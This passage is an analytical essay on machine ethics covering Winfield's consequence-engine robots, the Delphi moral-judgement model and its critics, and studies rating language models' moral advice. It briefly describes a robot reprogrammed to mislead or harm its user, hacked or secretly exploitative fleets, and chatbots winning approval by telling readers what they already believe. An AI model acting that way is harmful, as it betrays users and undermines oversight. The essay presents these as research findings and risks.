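The researchers would fix a list of critical works before counting citations. It might include Johnson (2006), Himma (2009), Tonkens (2009), van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) and Véliz (2021). They would then check which papers that describe machines cite each work, starting with the papers in the existing reviews.

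The researchers would need to account for publication dates. Véliz published her paper after all 49 papers in the Zürich survey, so none of them could have cited it, and it would be wrong to count this as neglect. Himma's paper is a fairer test because 33 of the 49 appeared in 2010 or later. For each critic, the researchers would divide the number of papers that cite the work by the number that could have cited it.

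Counting citations of critics such as Himma would also require a comparison with other philosophers, such as Moor, because many papers about machines are short conference papers that cite little philosophy of any kind. If 4 of the 33 papers cited Himma and 25 cited Moor, that would suggest builders read philosophy but tend to skip the critics. If only 5 cited Moor, it would suggest builders hardly read philosophy at all, and the low figure for Himma would not be evidence that they avoid critics in particular.

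Two people would then independently read and classify each citation, because a citation can mean very little. In the weakest cases, the builder only lists Himma among people who have written about moral agency. In stronger cases, the builder responds to him, and in the strongest, the builder changes a claim or a design and explains why. These three groups correspond to the stages of uptake. The last would be the most informative, even if it contained only two or three papers.

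Reversing the procedure would show whether critics cite papers about the machines. A philosopher who says that no machine can respond to moral reasons should probably examine a few of the machines that builders say can do so. If critics cite only Asimov, Moor and each other, builders are not solely responsible for the separation between the two groups.

Even a well-designed study could misjudge how much critics have influenced builders. A builder may hear an objection from a colleague or at a conference and drop the word "agent" without citing anyone. Another may cite a critic because a referee insisted. The study would therefore estimate how much of the published work engages with criticism, and the researchers would have to interview builders to find out what changed their minds.

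### Why builders and critics work apart

The reviews suggest some separation between papers that describe machines and papers on whether machine ethics makes sense. Several explanations are possible, and whether the separation is worrying depends on which of them are correct.

Tolmeijer and colleagues drew on the sociologist Richard Whitley, who classified research fields by how uncertain their members are about the work and how much they depend on one another. They judged that machine ethicists use very varied methods, disagree about which problems matter, and rely heavily on their peers for reputation. Researchers depend on one another's results but don't need to share expensive equipment, since anyone with a computer can join in.

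The team thought this would make machine ethics a "polycentric oligarchy" in Whitley's scheme. Such a field has several clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with clusters that hold very different views. At first glance, the team saw three clusters in machine ethics, working on norms for groups of interacting programs, on translating ethical theories into logic, and on modern machine learning.

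All three clusters consist of builders, because the survey left out the critics' papers. So the scheme, as the Zürich team applied it, explains why one builder might ignore another, but we would have to extend it to explain why builders ignore critics. The extension is plausible, since teams that don't share a test are unlikely to follow a dispute about Aristotle. But the team based their clusters on a first look and didn't map who cites whom. Builders and critics have also come together repeatedly, at the 2005 symposium, in the Andersons' 2011 collection and in the joint paper by Poulsen and his colleagues.

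Stenseke, whose analysis of computational demands showed that perfect moral machines are impossible, argued in 2022 that much of the trouble in machine ethics comes from confusion between disciplines. Philosophers and engineers bring different concepts, methods and aims, so they often misunderstand each other. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that a philosopher working alone may produce a theory too abstract to implement, while a computer scientist working alone may implement a theory that no philosopher would recognise.

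Engineers mean much less by "autonomous" than philosophers like Véliz do. If an engineer announces an autonomous moral agent and a philosopher replies that none exists, both may be right, and they could quickly clear up the disagreement by defining the word.

But confusion can't explain everything, because Véliz and the functionalists would still disagree even if they shared every definition. Collaboration between disciplines didn't remove every difficulty either. In Zürich, two philosophers and a computer scientist discussed the same four papers for several rounds and still couldn't agree on the ethical theory behind them.

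A more generous explanation is that builders and critics have sensibly divided the labour. Anaesthetists safely put people to sleep every day without an agreed theory of consciousness, and patients would be worse off if anaesthetists waited for one. Similarly, a builder can make the medication robot better at noticing fear without knowing whether the robot will ever be a moral agent, and the improvement is worthwhile either way.

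This is a good defence of builders who leave the coherence question to philosophers, but a poor one of how they have treated feasibility. Testing machines is their share of the work, and over half of the papers in the Zürich survey had no formal test or proof. Anaesthetists may not have a theory of consciousness, but they still check whether a patient is awake. The defence is also weak on desirability, because leaving that question to critics works only if their conclusions reach the people who decide what to build or buy.

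The last explanation is that "moral agent" is only a label. On this view, engineers use the term as they use "memory" for a computer's storage, without claiming that computers remember as people do. Arguments that machines lack free will or feelings are then irrelevant, because the builders never claimed that machines have them.

Tolmeijer and colleagues replaced "artificial moral agent" with "ethical machine" throughout, and could still describe and classify all the machines by their theories, methods and tests. If the builders' claims had depended on agency, this change should have caused serious problems. It is the best evidence in the reviews that most builders' claims don't depend on the word "agent". It also makes the division of labour more reasonable, because builders need not wait for an answer about agency if nothing in their papers depends on it.

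A label that is harmless inside a laboratory can still lead people outside to blame the machine instead of its makers, as Bryson and Véliz feared. Builders who mean nothing by the label could avoid this risk by dropping it, as the Zürich team did.

Builders would find it much harder to drop the word "ethical" than the word "agent". They need "ethical", or something like it, to explain why it matters that a machine learns to respect a patient's refusal. But in the grid experiments, we could relabel a patient's bedside as a wet floor without changing the program's behavior or scores. Builders can set aside whether their machines are agents, but they still have to show that the machines have learned ethics.

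## What experiments with moral machines have tested

When a robot fails to protect someone, its builders can always conclude that it needs a faster processor or a better rule. So for each experiment, it helps to ask whether a bad result could have counted against machine ethics itself.

### A robot that looks ahead

Experiments with real robots were rare at first. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two groups that had given physical robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. Most other work was theoretical or simulated.

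Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, began with a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. For each action the robot could take, the engine predicts what would happen to the robot and to the person, and scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

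| The robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot then takes the action safest for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and right, because a slow collision is better for her than a fall. Winfield and his co-authors noticed that this rule is very like Asimov's first law.

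The real experiment used small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. One robot, called A after Asimov, had a consequence engine, and another, called H, stood in for the human. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square, and only A received its position. A laptop ran the simulation about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to simulate ten seconds of each of about 30 possible actions.

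When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A drove into H's path every time, and H's collision avoidance turned it away. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, recalled that the team started writing the paper at this point but wanted to report more than that their robot worked. So they added a second stand-in for a human, which approached the hole at about the same time as the first.

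In 33 runs, A saved both robots 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. In the runs where it saved neither, it had enough time to save one. The videos showed that A set off towards one robot, detected the other, turned towards that one instead, and reached neither in time. Winfield called this dithering.

A had a failure rate of 42 per cent because the two H robots were in equal danger and it had no basis for choosing between them. When A did save one, slight differences in timing had usually broken the tie. A commenter on Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already solved this problem in a novel, where a robot facing two equally harmful options picks one at random and sticks to it. Michael Anderson later said much the same about evenly balanced duties.

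Winfield and colleagues had left out any rule for choosing whom to save because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is a good reason not to decide *which* person a robot should save. But hardly any ethicist thinks it is better to save nobody, so the team could have made A pick one person and stick to that choice without taking sides in a moral dispute.

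The trial with one H robot tested a small part of the feasibility question, which was whether a robot with this hardware could predict events fast enough to intervene. If A had kept arriving late, the answer would have been no. But the designers had made the moral decisions in advance, namely that a fall scores 10, a collision scores 4, and the human's safety comes before the robot's, and no result in the arena could have shown that these decisions were wrong.

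Winfield and his co-authors wrote that they were not calling the robot ethical in any sense that an ethicist might accept. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* quotes a claim they could make, which is that the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, consequences, but may not be able to choose the right action all things considered.

Later work mostly improved the design. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on proving how such a robot would behave. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that this meant replacing the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and who suffered it. A second version of the engine ran on humanoid robots and tested only a sample of actions. These refinements are useful, but none could have shown that the project was a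 mistake.

### Changing one line

Winfield's own doubts came from a different experiment. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) imagined a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, in which she has to guess which cup hides a ball. Her robot, Walter, has X-ray vision and can point to the right cup.

In the laboratory, two humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall played the woman and Walter, and two marked spots on the floor replaced the cups. Only Walter knew which spot was correct. Walter could do nothing, walk to either spot or point to either spot. About once a second, its software predicted where both robots would end up after each of these five actions, on the assumption that the woman would go wherever Walter pointed. It then scored the result for each robot as

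q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where *d* is the robot's final distance in metres from the *wrong* spot. If the spots are a metre apart, a robot that ends up on the wrong one scores about 0.08, and a robot that ends up on the right one scores almost 1.

Vanderelst and Winfield then made three versions of Walter by changing the line of code that determines which score to maximise.

| Version | What it maximises | If she heads for the right spot | If she heads for the wrong spot |
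|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Her score | Does nothing | Points to the right spot |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes there itself and blocks her | Goes to the right spot and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | Minus her score | Points to the wrong spot | Does nothing |

Suppose she is heading for the wrong spot. Her score will be 0.08 if Walter does nothing and nearly 1 if Walter points to the right spot, so the ethical version points. The aggressive version compares −0.08 with nearly −1, so it does nothing.

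Vanderelst and Winfield admitted that this was "hardly surprising". The effect of a minus sign is clear from the formula, so the experiment was a demonstration. It matters because of what they concluded about the desirability question, and because they later changed that conclusion.

In an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) reported the same three experiments but still advocated ethical robots. They thought engineers could not prevent misuse and that governments would have to. By 2018 they thought that, even with strong regulation, the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real robots whose failures could endanger people, such as driverless cars.

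The 2018 version reports the same experiments but changes the discussion of what could go wrong. It describes a manufacturer that secretly programs robots to exploit their users, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions, an owner or engineer who chooses bad settings, and hackers who turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Both versions suggest that a robot might have to check its ethical rules with a secure server. A robot that failed the check would shut down in the 2016 version, but in the 2018 version it would keep running *without* its explicit ethics. This makes sense only if a robot without them is safe enough to use.

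Winfield had built some of the best-known robots in machine ethics, and he publicly argued against one of the most obvious uses of such machines. This is unusually good evidence that someone inside the field took seriously the question of whether moral machines are desirable.

The argument may also count against robots with no explicit ethics. An ordinary driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid them, and a hacker could try to reverse that too. Vanderelst and Winfield replied that ordinary robots are much harder to turn into weapons, because an explicitly ethical robot concentrates its behaviour in a small number of rules. This is true of Walter, whose values fit on one line, but less obviously true of a car that combines many separate safety systems with a few ethical rules. The experiment didn't compare the two.

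### Delphi

Walter's designers wrote its values themselves. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried to teach a machine values from a very large number of people. Their public demonstration, Ask Delphi, launched on 14 October, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). Anyone could type in a situation and get a short verdict.

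In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, which they named the Commonsense Norm Bank. Many of the situations came from Reddit, but paid crowdworkers supplied the judgements. The team started with a model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on facts about the world. For example, we need to know about electricity to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

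Delphi's answers could be impressively sensitive to context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Philosophers who deny that anyone can write morality down as rules often rely on examples like these, and Delphi got them right even though no one had written rules for these cases.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers on 92.8 per cent of the Norm Bank examples it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model, matched them on 60.2 per cent. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, added GPT-4, which scored 79.5 per cent.

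The comparison favours Delphi, because it had trained on the Norm Bank, which supplied the test questions, and the other models had not. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when the researchers included examples in its instructions. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the data, fewer than 2,000 examples. So part of the gap may reflect familiarity with the kind of answer the Norm Bank contains rather than a better grasp of morality.

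The test could also hide disagreement, as a benchmark made only from cases people agreed on would. Three crowdworkers rated whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided. An answer that two people accepted and one rejected counted the same as one that all three accepted.

### What the public found

Members of the public soon got answers from Delphi that no one had expected from its results on a test set drawn from the Norm Bank. IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained to Offer Moral Advice* repeats an example from Vox in which someone asked whether they should commit genocide if it made everybody happy, and Delphi answered that they should. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi answered that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children is okay but spending $15 billion is wasteful.

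Delphi also gave conflicting answers depending on how a question was worded. IFLScience reports that it called abortion murder, but Picciano, on a City University of New York blog, reports that it replied "you should" when someone asked whether to have an abortion.

People chose these examples because they were shocking, so they can't be used to estimate how often Delphi went wrong. The demonstration received more than four million queries, and if only 1 per cent of the answers had been terrible, there would have been more than 40,000 terrible answers to share. But the failures did reveal a weakness that the accuracy figure had hidden. Crowdworkers had seldom judged questions as strange as these, and Delphi could not reason from ordinary cases to strange ones as a person would.

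The team reacted within days by adding a disclaimer, then conditions that visitors had to accept. They also changed the website's wording from "says" to "speculates" for Delphi's answers about what someone should do.

### The case against Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that no improvement in accuracy would solve the main problems. They first criticised the data, which mixed moral judgements with other kinds. One of Delphi's outputs was that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. This is sensible health advice, but someone who ignores it hasn't wronged anybody.

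Jiang's team had called Delphi a model of *descriptive* ethics, meaning that it reports what people think. Talat and colleagues' central objection was that as soon as Delphi judges a new case, it is telling someone what they ought to do. They also thought this undermined the team's claim that a diverse set of judgements was an advantage. A survey of moral opinion should include people who disagree, but a machine that must give one verdict can't reflect all their views.

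The objection holds for Delphi's original website, but not for every machine that predicts moral opinion. A pollster can predict that most Americans will call something wrong without calling it wrong herself. Delphi's website displayed "it's wrong" when it could have displayed "most of our crowdworkers would say this is wrong", which is a description that might be true or false. The switch to "speculates" made its answers slightly more like a pollster's predictions.

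Talat and colleagues also objected to treating the majority as an authority. They cited the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. They argued that treating morality this way is a category error, because a moral question, unlike the weight of an ox, has no single answer that we can check.

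Their conclusion is right even if moral questions have correct answers, because averaging works only when people's mistakes are largely independent. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if they all grew up with the same prejudice, they will tend to make the same mistake, and asking more people who share it won't help. Talat and colleagues gave the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe.

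Another objection was that Delphi's verdicts seem to represent everyone's views while nobody in particular is responsible for them. Each crowdworker can answer for a judgement they made, but none of them made Delphi's judgement about a new case, and Delphi can't be held responsible for it either. This doesn't quite follow, because the institute chose the data, trained the model and put it online. We can hold the institute responsible, just as we hold a newspaper responsible for an anonymous column.

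Finally, they questioned whether anyone needs such a machine. A seat belt protects people without understanding ethics, and they thought we could similarly build safety directly into AI systems while people kept making the moral decisions. They called this part of their paper "Unsafe at Any Accuracy", after Ralph Nader's attack on the American car industry. Their argument answers the desirability question, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins had argued similarly about robots.

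Colin Allen, one of the founders of machine ethics, was also unhappy with Delphi and had written a critique of it with Brett Karlan. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, he told Wendell Wallach that he had been "a little bit disturbed" to see how the project unfolded.

### What the Delphi team changed

Jiang and her colleagues revised their paper after the launch. They changed the title, added a section on possible counterarguments, and discussed Talat and colleagues' central objection, that generating ethical judgements reinforces norms. Talat and colleagues had also complained that the original paper represented almost exclusively the views of computer scientists, and the revised version included the philosopher Regina Rini as an author.

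The claims also became more modest. The first version of the paper credited Delphi with "strong moral reasoning capabilities". In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues describe it as a system that predicts the moral judgements of American participants, most of them educated and white. They say it is not ready to guide everyday decisions, and leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor should ever give people direct ethical advice.

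The researchers also tested Delphi for bias, by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, or about 105, but the rate was 6.07 per cent for groups defined by wealth or social class. When the researchers wrote that people *should have* each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore have been cynical but accurate descriptions of places where poor people can't exercise their rights. If so, the test results were affected by the same confusion between describing and prescribing that critics had found in Delphi.

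Jiang's team tried to improve Delphi in two ways. They paid people to judge 78,131 questions that the public had asked Delphi, then trained an improved version on those judgments. The new version made roughly half as many errors about rights. They also built a hybrid that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. In 1991, Gips had found Gert's system reasonable but hard to program. The hybrid breaks a situation into parts, such as "genocide" and "creating jobs", collects verdicts on each part from Delphi and from the rules, and looks for the most consistent overall set of verdicts.

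The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better on deliberately difficult questions and 2 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. The team evidently thought it was an improvement even though it agreed with the crowd slightly less, so they must have had some standard other than agreement with the crowd. They thereby conceded much of what Talat and colleagues had said about majorities. The team presented the change as a step towards Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

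Judged by how the builders responded to criticism, this is one of the better cases in machine ethics. They answered objections in print, changed the machine and reduced their claims. The critics may not deserve all the credit, because the public demonstration had already embarrassed the team and supplied the data for one of the repairs. The team also kept the underlying idea, still concluding that researchers need to teach AI systems explicitly with "moral textbooks", even though the scores of newer general models had been rising without them.

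### Testing language models

General chatbots now answer the kind of questions people once asked Delphi. As LaCroix and Luccioni note, there is no accepted standard for scoring the answers. But we can test whether a model is consistent without knowing the right answers, because if it gives incompatible verdicts on the same case, at least one must be wrong.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o, with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule to get a better result, the models were more inclined than people to do nothing.

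A follow-up with 474 people found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might tell a nurse not to accept a patient's refusal, but also tell her not to override it if she asked about that instead. The human participants did not show this bias. Cheung and her co-authors traced the biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

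This experiment could have found that the models judged consistently, but it found that they did not. The result doesn't rule out a machine that could, especially since the inconsistency probably came from a particular kind of training that developers can change. Companies have also replaced these models several times since, and newer ones may do better, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

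Other researchers have asked people to rate the models' moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) adapted the test that Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed in 2000. They showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked who had written each one, they guessed correctly more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4's were better.

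Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They asked 900 Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's *New York Times* column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These results are remarkable by the founders' own standard. Allen and his co-authors would have counted the first as success on the comparative version of their test, at least as far as talk is concerned. But ratings are a poor measure of moral competence. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's opinion of an AI's moral verdict depends on whether they already agree with it and on how they feel about AI in general. A chatbot could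 therefore earn high ratings by inferring what its readers believe and expressing it well.

Haas and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, describe a related difficulty, which they call the facsimile problem, in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. A model may give a good answer because it has identified what matters morally, or because it has seen many similar answers. They recommend testing models on cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his son and the son's wife can have a child. A model that relies on superficial resemblance might condemn this as incest, while a model that works from the reasons incest is wrong should find that most of them don't apply.

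We could do something similar with the medication robot. Researchers would change one detail that matters, such as whether the patient understands what she is refusing, and separately change ten that don't, such as her name and the colour of the pill. They would state in advance how often the verdict should change. A robot whose verdicts changed with the colour of the pill would have failed, even if its explanations sounded wise. If successive models, each trained on more data, kept failing in this way, that would be evidence against the claim that machines can learn moral judgement from examples.

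A good result would support the claim that machines can make sound moral decisions, though it would not convince Véliz or Himma that machines are moral agents.

### What developers say about their models

Developers can train a model to behave well without claiming that it is a moral agent, as people train guide dogs. The Delphi team eventually took roughly this position. They used Delphi to help detect hate speech and to steer a story-writing program towards kinder plots, and neither use requires Delphi to be responsible for anything. But they described Delphi less carefully, writing in their first paper that it "can reason about equity and inclusion" and shows "cultural awareness". Talat and colleagues collected such phrases and remarked that nobody says an engineer has "empowered" a lift to go up.

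OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public *Model Spec*. In versions from 2025, OpenAI instructs them not to make confident claims either way about whether they are conscious. Philosophers have proposed consciousness as one condition for moral agency, and OpenAI can specify good behaviour without settling whether its models meet it.

Anthropic goes further in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It hopes Claude will be a good, wise and virtuous agent, and says it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its ability to theorise. It also says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude is conscious or has moral status. So Anthropic leaves open whether anyone could wrong Claude, but it treats Claude as something that can act well or badly, which it assumes without argument in most of the document.

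Gudmunsen, and Sison and Redín, doubted that a machine's goals could be its own if somebody else had designed them. Anthropic briefly answers that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude's choices can be its own if they coherently express values that Claude endorses on reflection. This is a respectable position in the philosophy of free will, and defenders of machine agency have made the same reply using the example of nurses and their teachers.

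But a nurse's teachers did not also train her to endorse what they taught her. If Claude says it endorses its values, the training that gave it those values may explain the answer as well as real endorsement would, so asking it is a weak test. Researchers would need to find out whether Claude can reject a value its developers tried to instil when it meets a good argument against that value. Developers have reason to be nervous about that experiment, because a model that could reject a bad value might also reject a good one.
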